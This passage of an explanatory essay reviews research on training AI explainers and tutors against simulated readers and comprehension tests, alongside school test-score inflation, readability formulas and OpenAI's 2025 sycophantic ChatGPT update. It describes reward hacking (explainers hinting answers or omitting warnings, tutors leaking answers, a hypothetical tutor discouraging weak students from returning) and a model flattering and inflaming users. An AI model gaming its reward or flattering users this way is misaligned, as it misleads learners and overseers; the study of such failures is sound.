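This would matter little if simulated readers took the same shortcuts as people. Hong and Roth (2026) gave the counterfactual test to both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. Readers then predicted its answers to altered versions, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". The human readers were 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. The simulated readers were GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1.

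Explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations led people away from a correct guess. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call policing dangerous.

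The simulated readers seemed to benefit far more. Across explanations from GPT-4 and two other models, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, people had to guess every time, while the simulated readers could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. Much of the apparent gain came from declining less often. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's explanations, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about three points on average, close to the human result. A reward based on the larger figure would mostly favour explanations that made the reader willing to guess.

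The individual predictions didn't match well either. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as the human participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, when coin flips would have matched half the time. The stronger model matched them about 57% of the time in both conditions. Agreement was weaker than in the earlier work Hong and Roth had cited to justify using simulated readers, in which language models agreed closely with human judges.

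Sun's thesis presents two methods for generating explanations that reflect a model's workings more accurately, one of which points out where pieces of evidence agree or conflict. Human raters generally found these explanations less repetitive and more helpful, but the ratings don't measure whether people could predict the model's next answer.

### What an explainer can learn from its reader

A simulated reader's shortcuts do more damage in training than in a one-off comparison. Suppose developers reward an explainer for the reader's accuracy in the test with hidden class names. By Poché and colleagues' figures, the best real explanations would raise the reward by about 0.116, while naming the class alone would raise it by 0.138. Training would push the explainer towards naming the class, even if its explanations were more informative at first.

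What the simulated reader learned in training can distort the reward too. A language model trained on medical textbooks may have already learned that the new drug is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. It will then predict the hospital AI's decisions about those patients correctly whether or not the explanation mentions kidneys, so the explainer can leave them out without lowering its reward. If explanations are also penalised for length, leaving them out raises the reward. A lay member of the committee would then never hear about the danger.

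*Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests scoring a model's explanations of itself by how well an outside reader can use them to predict its behaviour, and using that score in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models with this kind of score, applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one version, they added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. A simulated reader then used the model's reasoning to predict how the model would have answered without the cue. The model scored well if its reasoning accurately showed whether the cue had influenced its answer.

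Hase and Potts also tested a second version, in which another language model wrote the altered questions. To stop the simulated reader from solving the task itself, they kept only the questions that the reader and the trained model answered differently. A reader that gave its own answer would then predict the trained model's answer wrongly, so it had to use the model's reasoning.

Training improved the simulated reader's performance by 35 points on the questions with cues, but by only 2 points on the more general ones. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. Perhaps the models had learned to report a particular kind of influence, not to describe their reasoning accurately in general. When a model's reasoning misled the reader during training, the model rewrote it to mention the cue explicitly, up to ten times, until the reader predicted correctly.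 This may teach honest disclosure, but it also selects whatever wording works on that reader. The scores measure how well a language model could predict another model, and Hong and Roth's results suggest that people might gain much less.

Sun found a similar limit when training models on different automatic measures of *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an answer. Improving one measure did not consistently improve the others. Some of the training made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while some barely changed how the text looked.

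### Testing people after the training

Shu and colleagues trained an explainer on a simulated reader and then tested it on people, although the people judged texts instead of predicting a model. Each participant read a short social media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. Below the post was a list of hints beginning "Look for...", which were not allowed to state the answer. With hints from three leading commercial models, the volunteers in the first stage were right only 51.3% of the time.

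The researchers used the volunteers' judgements to build a simulated reader. It consisted of five small networks, which took a language model's internal representation of a post and its hints and estimated how likely people were to answer "AI". It predicted 71.0% of individual judgements correctly on posts it hadn't seen. The researchers calculated that no predictor could do better than about 72.9% without knowing who was answering, because people disagree with one another.

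They then trained a model to write hints. If *q* is the simulated reader's estimate of the probability that a person will answer correctly, the main part of the reward is

r = 1 + ln q, with a minimum of −5

A hint scores 0.89 if it gives people a 90% chance of being right, 0.31 if it leaves them at 50%, and −1.30 if it misleads nine in ten of them. The logarithm therefore penalises seriously misleading hints more than it rewards very good ones.

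For comparison, Shu and colleagues trained three other versions of the same model. They randomly assigned 693 new participants to the four versions and estimated how accurate people were with each, allowing for differences between participants and between posts.

| What the training reward was based on | People's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simulated reader fitted to people's judgements | 63.7% |
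| A simulated reader fitted to a language model's judgements | 55.1% |
| Whether the explainer classified the post correctly itself | 54.6% |
| Which hints a language model preferred | 51.0% |

The first two versions differed only in whose judgements the simulated reader learned to imitate. The language model was told to judge the posts using the hints, as people did, but it was right 76.4% of the time. It could already recognise AI writing, so it didn't need hints that would help someone who couldn't. The simulated reader fitted to the model's judgements predicted them almost perfectly, but those judgements were still unlike people's.

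This is good evidence that training against a simulated reader can produce explanations that help people, provided the reader has learned from enough human behaviour. In this experiment, that took more than 21,000 human judgements for one narrow task. The researchers also trained against the simulated reader for only a short time. The reader had learned from hints written by other models, so longer training might have produced new kinds of hint that it wrongly predicted would help.

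What the participants understood is less clear, because a hint can imply an answer without stating it. One AI-written post described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint that mentions the post's "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests that an AI wrote it, whereas one that mentions its "informal emotive language" suggests a person did. In the first stage, volunteers recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints used words associated with AI, such as "balanced" or "polished", but only 37.3% when they used words associated with people.

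The explainer could therefore earn more reward by working out who had written a post and choosing words that signalled its answer. It was capable of this, since the version trained to classify posts itself reached 85.7% accuracy. Such hints can still improve people's decisions, as a trustworthy colleague's opinion can. But the participants always had the hints in front of them, whereas a simulatability test removes explanations before asking for predictions. Someone who had learned only to answer "AI" whenever a hint contained the word "balanced" would do well in this experiment but be no better than before at judging posts without hints.

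## Trials of what people can do once the AI is gone

People taking an unaided test can't use the AI, unlike the participants in Shu and colleagues' experiment, so these tests are the closest existing thing to Armstrong's comprehension exam. Researchers have given them to school pupils, physics students, programmers and chess grandmasters, mostly after the participants had used AI tools that nobody had trained to raise the scores.

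### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, then the students practised on problems and sat an exam without help. During practice, one group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions, written with teachers, to give hints rather than the answer. The third had no AI.

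During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. These percentages are relative, so if the group without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

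Someone judging the two AI tools by practice scores would have picked the less harmful one, but would also have expected both to beat having no AI, which neither did. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without any clear gain in what students could do alone.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice and, when they succeeded, did worse on their own. The students didn't seem to notice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

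Because both tools used the same model, the instructions must account for the difference between them. Those instructions told the model to withhold answers, but also gave it the teachers' solutions and common student mistakes, so the trial can't show how much each part helped.

### A physics tutor

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) got a much better result from an AI tutor they had built for a Harvard physics course. The 194 undergraduates in the two-week trial studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the other. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and the other in class, and took a test before and after each lesson.

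Students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, and in less time. The comparison was demanding because the class used *active learning*, in which students work on problems together instead of listening to a lecture. A teaching specialist at the University of Virginia, who has long argued for active learning, was "a little alarmed" by the result but glad that the researchers hadn't compared the tutor with a lecture. He thinks the result supports using AI to prepare students for class. In the Harvard Gazette, the researchers similarly recommend saving class time for advanced problems and group work.

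Students also felt more engaged with the tutor. In this trial, their feelings and their test scores both favoured it, although feeling engaged is different from feeling that you understand.

According to the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the tutor followed the same teaching practices as the class. This is probably a large part of why it worked, but the trial can't confirm that because it had no group using an ordinary chatbot. Students with the tutor could also go at their own pace, while the class had to move on together. A well-written booklet with exercises would also have allowed this, but nobody tested one. The students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

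### Programmers learning a new library

The programmers in the next trial had a practical reason to understand the AI's code, because they might later have to debug it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

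The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic. The chart in the same summary shows a score nearer 65% for the group without AI, which fits the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 that Engineer's Codex reports. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Anthropic suggests that the group without AI learned to find errors by running into more of them and fixing them.

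The difference in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 (small) to 1.3 (very large). The quiz also gave little weight to writing code, the skill whose loss may matter least to an engineer who expects to keep using AI.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

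| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

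The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, no worse than the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Everyone in the table had the same assistant, so its design can't explain the difference. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio to begin with. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the habits caused the scores, and the best score comes from only two people.

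The engineers filled in a short survey after the quiz, but Anthropic's summary doesn't report the results, so it doesn't show whether the AI group knew how little they had learned.

### Trials from later in 2026

Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concluded that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without pedagogical safeguards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, however, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some students use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay, and barred others from using it. About a week later, all the students took a longer test and wrote a new essay without AI or any other resources. The students who had been allowed AI had learned more.

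About 69% of the students allowed to use AI did so. They used it mainly to explain difficult concepts (44%) or summarise the reading (23%), and only 16% had it draft their answers. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up, and enjoyed learning more. Among those who used AI, 88% called it helpful, so students' impressions of their learning matched their test results on average. That figure doesn't show whether the students who felt most helped learned the most.

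The two experiments may have had different results because the AI replaced different work. Students learn to solve equations by solving them, so a chatbot that solves them takes away the practice. Someone studying a topic for an essay learns mostly by reading, so an AI that polishes their sentences can leave more time for learning. If this explanation is right, safeguards matter most when the AI can do the work people need to practise.

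*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied the choice to ask for help. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the third round. The first round gives a baseline for each person's skill. But people who were struggling or losing interest during the second round probably asked more often, and would probably have done worse in the third round anyway.

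The nurse's job on the health committee resembles the essay more than the equations. An AI that summarises the evidence may leave her more time to think about it, since she doesn't need to practise writing a drug schedule. But an AI that lists a plan's weaknesses for her could deprive her of the practice she needs in spotting them herself.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In all of these trials, people were learning something that other people already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to teach people something that perhaps only the chess program AlphaZero had learned. Kim and colleagues later used AlphaZero as their main example of a teacher.

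The researchers first had to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge corresponding to a direction in the program's internal representation of a position. They looked for concepts that explained a whole sequence of moves, then kept those that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. The concepts came without verbal descriptions, and the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, explains that the researchers avoided needing a new vocabulary by relying on champions' ability to see patterns in examples of very good play.

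Four grandmasters each attempted chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

These rises are based on very few puzzles. Each player saw between 36 and 48 over the three stages, so the percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, which took their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, a change that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

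Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the improvement could have other explanations. The later puzzles may have been slightly easier. The players may also have learned that the right answer in this experiment was usually a strange-looking move. A grandmaster who knew that could improve by rejecting the natural move and looking for an odd one, without grasping any particular concept. The researchers could have tested this with a second group who studied AlphaZero's strange moves from unrelated positions and then took the same final test.

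The result is still the best available evidence that people can learn something from an AI that no person could have taught them. But it comes from four of the world's best players, in a game where all the facts are visible on the board. A committee trying to learn what an AI has found about a cancer's biology would have neither advantage.

### A tutor rewarded when its student succeeds

None of these trials trained the AI on its pupils' results. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) did train a tutor on a pupil's results, but the pupil was a language model.

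Their tutor was a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and its student was another small model. They chose maths problems that the student, working alone, could each solve between 1% and 60% of the time. The two models talked for up to 16 turns. In half of the conversations the student tried the problem first, and in the rest the tutor began. Afterwards, the student answered the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the first part of the tutor's reward, r_sol.

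A tutor can easily raise this share by stating the answer. The researchers therefore had another language model judge whether the tutor had given the answer away and whether it had helped as a good teacher would. The judge answered each question twice. The second part of the reward, r_ped, is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The whole reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

A conversation earns r_sol if it satisfies the judge and r_sol − λ if it doesn't, where λ is the penalty.

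A short calculation estimates how large the penalty, λ, needs to be. If the tutor states the answer, the student will nearly always repeat it, so the tutor earns about 1 − λ. If the tutor only guides the student, who then succeeds with probability p, the tutor's expected reward is p. Guiding therefore earns more when p is greater than 1 − λ. With no penalty, guiding never earns more than stating the answer. With λ = 0.75, it earns more once the student succeeds more than a quarter of the time. With λ above 1, even a conversation that teaches nothing earns more than one that gives the answer away.

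The researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several values of λ and tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family checked whether the tutors gave away answers, so that a tutor couldn't do well just by learning to satisfy the judge used in training. Another model, not used in training, scored the quality of the teaching.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave the answer away | Teaching score |
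|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Rewarded only by the judge | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

Without a penalty for giving away the answer, training produced a tutor that did so nine times out of ten, even though it was instructed not to. Adding the penalty reduced the student's success somewhat but prevented most of these leaks. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 also beat the untrained one on all three measures, so optimising for results improved the tutor once giving away the answer was penalised.

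The trade-off isn't smooth, because the tutor with λ = 1 gave away more answers than the one with λ = 0.75 and its student also did slightly worse. Differences of this size probably come from chance variation between training runs, so the table is a poor guide to the best value of λ.

The calculation also suggests that leaks should stop once λ is above 1, but 15.1% of conversations still contained one at λ = 1.25. The judge used in training may have missed some leaks that the second judge caught. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with a low penalty sometimes gave the answer away in fragments, through questions such as "2+3=?". A student who answers five such questions can finish the problem without choosing any of the steps, so a judge has to decide how small a step a question can ask for before it counts as giving the answer away.

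### A student with the transcript in front of it

In the final test, the student model answered the problem it had just discussed and could still read the whole conversation, so the test was not unaided. Nothing inside the model had changed, so it would have been no better at a similar problem the next day. The reward measured how useful the transcript was to someone who still had it, which is closer to the practice score in the Turkish experiment than to the exam score.

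That experiment also suggests how the penalty might affect real pupils. GPT Base resembles the tutor trained without a penalty, and GPT Tutor resembles the ones trained with it. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its pupils did about as well in the exam as those with no AI. A tutor that withholds answers may therefore avoid harm without teaching much. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect something similar of LearnLM, Google's specialised tutoring model. One version gave away the answer in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points.

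Whether a tutor withholds the answer is only a proxy for how well it teaches. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised problems in four areas of mathematics, some of them with worked solutions written by ChatGPT. Those people improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The judge in the tutoring experiment would have rejected these solutions because they give away the answer, but someone who studies a worked solution can learn a method for the next problem.

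To fix this, the developers could remove the conversation and then test the student on a related problem, but they would have to update the student model after each lesson or use human students. Otherwise the student would retain nothing from any tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that assessing real learning calls for a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned, and that they haven't validated their method with real students.

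### What a delay and new problems rule out

Removing the AI rules out the simplest problem, which is that it does the work for the person being tested. Using new problems also prevents people from relying on answers they memorised during the lesson, and delaying the test excludes knowledge that fades quickly, such as a phrase still fresh in memory. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that psychologists have long distinguished performing well from learning, and that controlled studies have repeatedly found that AI raises performance while leaving later unaided ability flat or lower.

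Few of the trials had all three features. The mathematics, physics and programming trials tested people within minutes or hours of the lesson, and only Contractor and Reyes waited a week. It would be useful to know whether the physics students kept their advantage, or whether the engineers without AI forgot Trio as quickly as those who had it.

Even a delayed test on new problems can reward teaching to the test if the problems are roughly predictable. Schools have seen this when preparing pupils for a familiar exam format. An AI tutor trained for a year on tests like these would have far more chances to adapt to the format than any of the tools in these trials had.

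### What it would cost to train on such tests

The tutoring experiment ran eight conversations for each of its 10,000 training problems, or 80,000 conversations in one pass through the set. If the students were people and were tested a week later, the rewards for each round of training would arrive after a week, so a hundred rounds would take nearly two years.

Even comparing two finished tools takes many participants. A trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is 29 people per group for an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, and about 390 for a difference of 0.2, which is more likely between two decent briefings. A health authority with one committee of five could not tell from its own members which of two briefings had taught them more.

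Delaying the test creates another problem, because some people don't come back. Say that half of a group of 100 would score 80% on the later test and the other half 40%, for an average of 60%. If 20 of the weaker half drop out, the average among those who return is 65%. An AI tutor could therefore raise its measured results by five points just by discouraging the people it had failed to teach from returning, and a training procedure based on those results would reward this as if it were better teaching.

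Companies that run AI systems can see millions of conversations, but not what users can do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* contrasts these usage records with experiments, which can measure learning but only on a small scale. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove AI is broadly eroding skills.

Existing exams and competitions that ban AI could fill part of the gap cheaply. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use, and checks their skill against results from elite contests held without AI. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the elite teams. Among newer users who had reached one of the elite contests, a larger shift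 towards the pattern was associated with better results there.

The paper interprets this as the contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and keeping out those who use it to replace practice. Nobody assigned the users to either habit, so we can't tell from the figures which habit would suit a given person. The figures do illustrate that studying only the people who qualified would be misleading, because AI use looks beneficial in that group.

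### Who holds the answer key

Marking each of these tests required knowing the correct answers. Teachers knew the mathematics, lecturers knew the physics, Trio's behaviour is documented, and each of the simulated student's problems had a single known number as its answer. The tutors depended on this knowledge too, since GPT Tutor's instructions included the teachers' solutions.

Chess is the exception, because AlphaZero supplied the answers. The grandmasters had good reason to accept its moves as correct, even the strange-looking ones, because AlphaZero had beaten opponents stronger than they were, and the rules of chess make the winner clear. A game takes a few hours, so a program can build up such a record quickly. The researchers could also have checked whether the grandmasters won more games after the lessons, though with four players that would have taken a great many games.

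An AI that proposes cancer treatments would have to build its record from patients' outcomes, which take years to come in.

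## What happened when comprehension measures became targets outside the laboratory

Schools and regulators have used measures of understanding as targets for decades, while AI researchers have usually trained a system against one for a few days or weeks. The records from schools and regulators therefore give a better idea of what happens when a measure remains a target for a long time, although they don't come from planned experiments.

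### Two tests of the same subject

A test is *high-stakes* if its results bring rewards or penalties. Kentucky had one in the 1990s, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). The state promised teachers money for better results, and schools faced rewards and sanctions (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose a great deal. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether pupils had learned more or the scores had become inflated.

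Giving similar pupils a second test that nobody has a reason to prepare for can help show whether gains on the first are real. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is such a test. It samples pupils from each participating state, and the results have no consequences for them or their teachers. If Kentucky's fourth-graders had become better readers, their scores should have risen on both NAEP and the state's own test, KIRIS. But between 1992 and 1994, their reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS and slipped slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). Koretz told the paper that "the gains in the state test were bogus".

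Kentucky's later record is harder to interpret. Its NAEP reading scores had risen by 1998, but a critic pointed out that the state had excluded some pupils from the exam. Education Week (1999) reports that the federal statistics agency hired a researcher to estimate how those pupils would have scored, and that the critic rejected the estimate too.

Pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, or TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the state used the results in judging teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. If scores are normally distributed, an average pupil in 1998 would have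 scored higher than about 55% of the 1994 pupils on NAEP, but higher than between 62% and 69% of them on TAAS.

The inflated scores also hid who was falling behind. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and black fourth-graders was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. The gap on TAAS was about half as large. White and minority pupils' TAAS scores were converging, and Texas officials said they were closing the gap.

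Some of the improvement was real. Texas's fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend, though the gains on TAAS were larger. Texas and Kentucky may also be extreme cases. Andrew Ho found in 2007 that two-year gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states.

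### How teaching to the test opens the gap

Texas released the TAAS questions after each exam. Each year's new questions had much the same topics, terminology, graphics and formats, so teachers could use old papers to prepare pupils for the next exam. NAEP is harder to prepare for because each pupil answers only a sample of a much larger set of questions. In this respect, it resembles Armstrong's comprehension exam.

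An invented example shows how far the two scores can separate. Suppose a subject consists of 100 skills, the state test regularly covers 40 of them, and pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the rest. Teachers then move lesson time to the tested skills, so pupils master 80% of those but only 35% of the others. The state test score rises from 50% to 80%. Mastery of the whole subject rises from 50% to

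0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 35% = 53%,

and a test that samples all 100 skills would show only that small gain. No teacher in this example has cheated or taught anything false. They have shifted their effort towards whatever the test covers, as Wang and Huang's model predicts an AI would.

Koretz argues in another Education Week (2008) article that scores become inflated when teachers neglect important material that isn't on the test, even if everything on the test is important. He therefore rejects the common defence that teaching to the test does no harm if the test covers the right things. He adds that Kentucky's test was based on the state's own standards, yet its scores showed some of the most serious inflation on record. In his view, matching teaching too closely to the test can worsen the problem by making the test more predictable.

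Test preparation can also teach the subject, as when a teacher spends an extra hour on fractions because they are on the test. Teaching pupils to eliminate two of the four options mostly teaches them the format. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) therefore classifies kinds of preparation by how they are likely to affect the validity of score gains.

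Klein and colleagues found another sign of trouble when they gave three outside tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. They calculated the correlations between scores on different tests, first across pupils and then across school averages.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside science test and outside mathematics test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
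| TAAS mathematics and outside mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Scores on two tests normally correlate more strongly when averaged by school, because averaging cancels out individual pupils' luck. Here, though, a school's average in TAAS mathematics was almost uncorrelated with its average on another mathematics test, possibly because schools differed in how much they prepared pupils for TAAS. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.46. Klein and colleagues are also reluctant to generalise because they did not choose the schools to be representative.

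### Could something else explain the gap?

Klein and colleagues call test preparation a plausible explanation for the difference but say they do not know its real sources. All Texas schools came under the same system, so there was no comparison group without stakes. Some other explanations fit the figures badly. Texas excluded more disabled pupils from NAEP over time, and more pupils dropped out or repeated a year, but those changes would have raised the NAEP average too. Some pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which could make the gap between groups look narrower than it was, but this would have reduced the overall gains on TAAS.

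Cheating is a more serious rival explanation, since teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils. *Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes alone inflate scores, and lists lax security, cheating by educators and changes in motivation among the other possible causes. Pupils may have tried harder on TAAS as its consequences became clearer, but not on NAEP. The two tests may also have measured somewhat different skills.

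Other researchers at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had earlier praised Texas for its gains on NAEP. Klein and colleagues published their study two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how it seemed to contradict the earlier one. The two studies used different data and addressed different questions. The earlier study compared states after allowing for their pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues examined whether gains on TAAS also appeared on other tests.

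People can decide whether to rely on a score without settling part of this dispute, because cheating, narrow preparation and extra effort on the day all make a rise in scores overstate what pupils have learned. Klein and colleagues suggest *audit testing*, in which a state periodically gives an outside test to check its own results. Checking an AI's briefings with a measure kept out of its training is the same precaution.

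### A formula for readable text

School tests at least ask the reader something. A *readability formula* estimates how hard a text is from the text alone, which makes it cheap enough to write into law. The best known is the Flesch reading ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Suppose an insurance policy averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. Its score is 206.835 − 25.4 − 143.8, or about 38. If the insurer splits every sentence in half without changing a word, the score rises to about 50.

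A readability score can decide whether an insurance policy is legal. The association of US state insurance regulators has a model law that sets a minimum score of 40 for life and health policies, and many states have adopted some version of it. The model law counts any words ending in a full stop, colon or semicolon as a sentence, so an insurer can raise the score by replacing commas with semicolons. The insurer can also leave out medical terms and any words the policy defines when calculating the score.

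As a measurement, the formula makes sense. Writers tend to use longer words and sentences for difficult subjects, so the score can help to sort existing books by difficulty. But it ignores the order of the words. A sentence printed backwards has the same score as the original. Take this one:

- We will not pay for a theft that you report late unless you were in hospital.

It scores about 85. The following version scores about 98:

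- We will not pay for a theft that you report late. Time in hospital may count.

The second version scores as easier to read on the formula, but a patient who reported a theft late can no longer tell whether the insurer will pay. Splitting the sentence removed "unless", the word that connected the two facts. This is causal Goodhart, because the writer shortened the sentences without changing what made short sentences a sign of easy reading.

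Thomas Duffy and Paula Kabance tested this kind of rewriting in experiments published in 1982. They revised passages by using simpler words, shorter sentences or both, which improved the readability scores considerably but made little practical difference to how well people understood the passages.

That result is evidence against rewriting a text to suit the formula, but it doesn't show that a legal minimum is useless. An insurer whose policy contains sentences of 150 words may have to rewrite it properly to pass, and a good writer will also improve things the formula doesn't measure. A minimum also gives insurers less reason to push up the score than a reward for the highest one would, because an insurer that already passes with a score of 50 gains nothing by reaching 90. To find out whether such laws have helped, researchers would have to test how well policyholders understand policies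 from before and after the laws, and allow for everything else that changed in the meantime.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

For a short time in April 2025, OpenAI optimised ChatGPT, a product in everyday use, with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The updated model, a version of GPT-4o, became too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

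The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automatic evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

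The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of reactions as the new reward, so a model that had become better at winning approval would also do better in the trial. The expert testers' impressions were informal, but they shared NAEP's advantage, since nobody had trained the model to improve them. OpenAI has since said that it will formally consider behaviour before each release and may block a release because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

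The case gives only indirect evidence about comprehension. OpenAI rewarded approval and never measured whether users' understanding changed. The case is relevant to felt understanding by analogy, because people can quickly say "this was clear" or give a thumbs-up without having learned anything. The cause is also uncertain, because the update combined several changes. To isolate the effect of the new signal, OpenAI would have had to train two versions that differed only in that signal.

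One of the remedies OpenAI planned in its first statement was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could replace the old proxy with a similar one. It would help if people came to regret advice that had pleased them at first, but someone who never discovers that an explanation was wrong can remain satisfied with it for years.

### Text from models trained for something else

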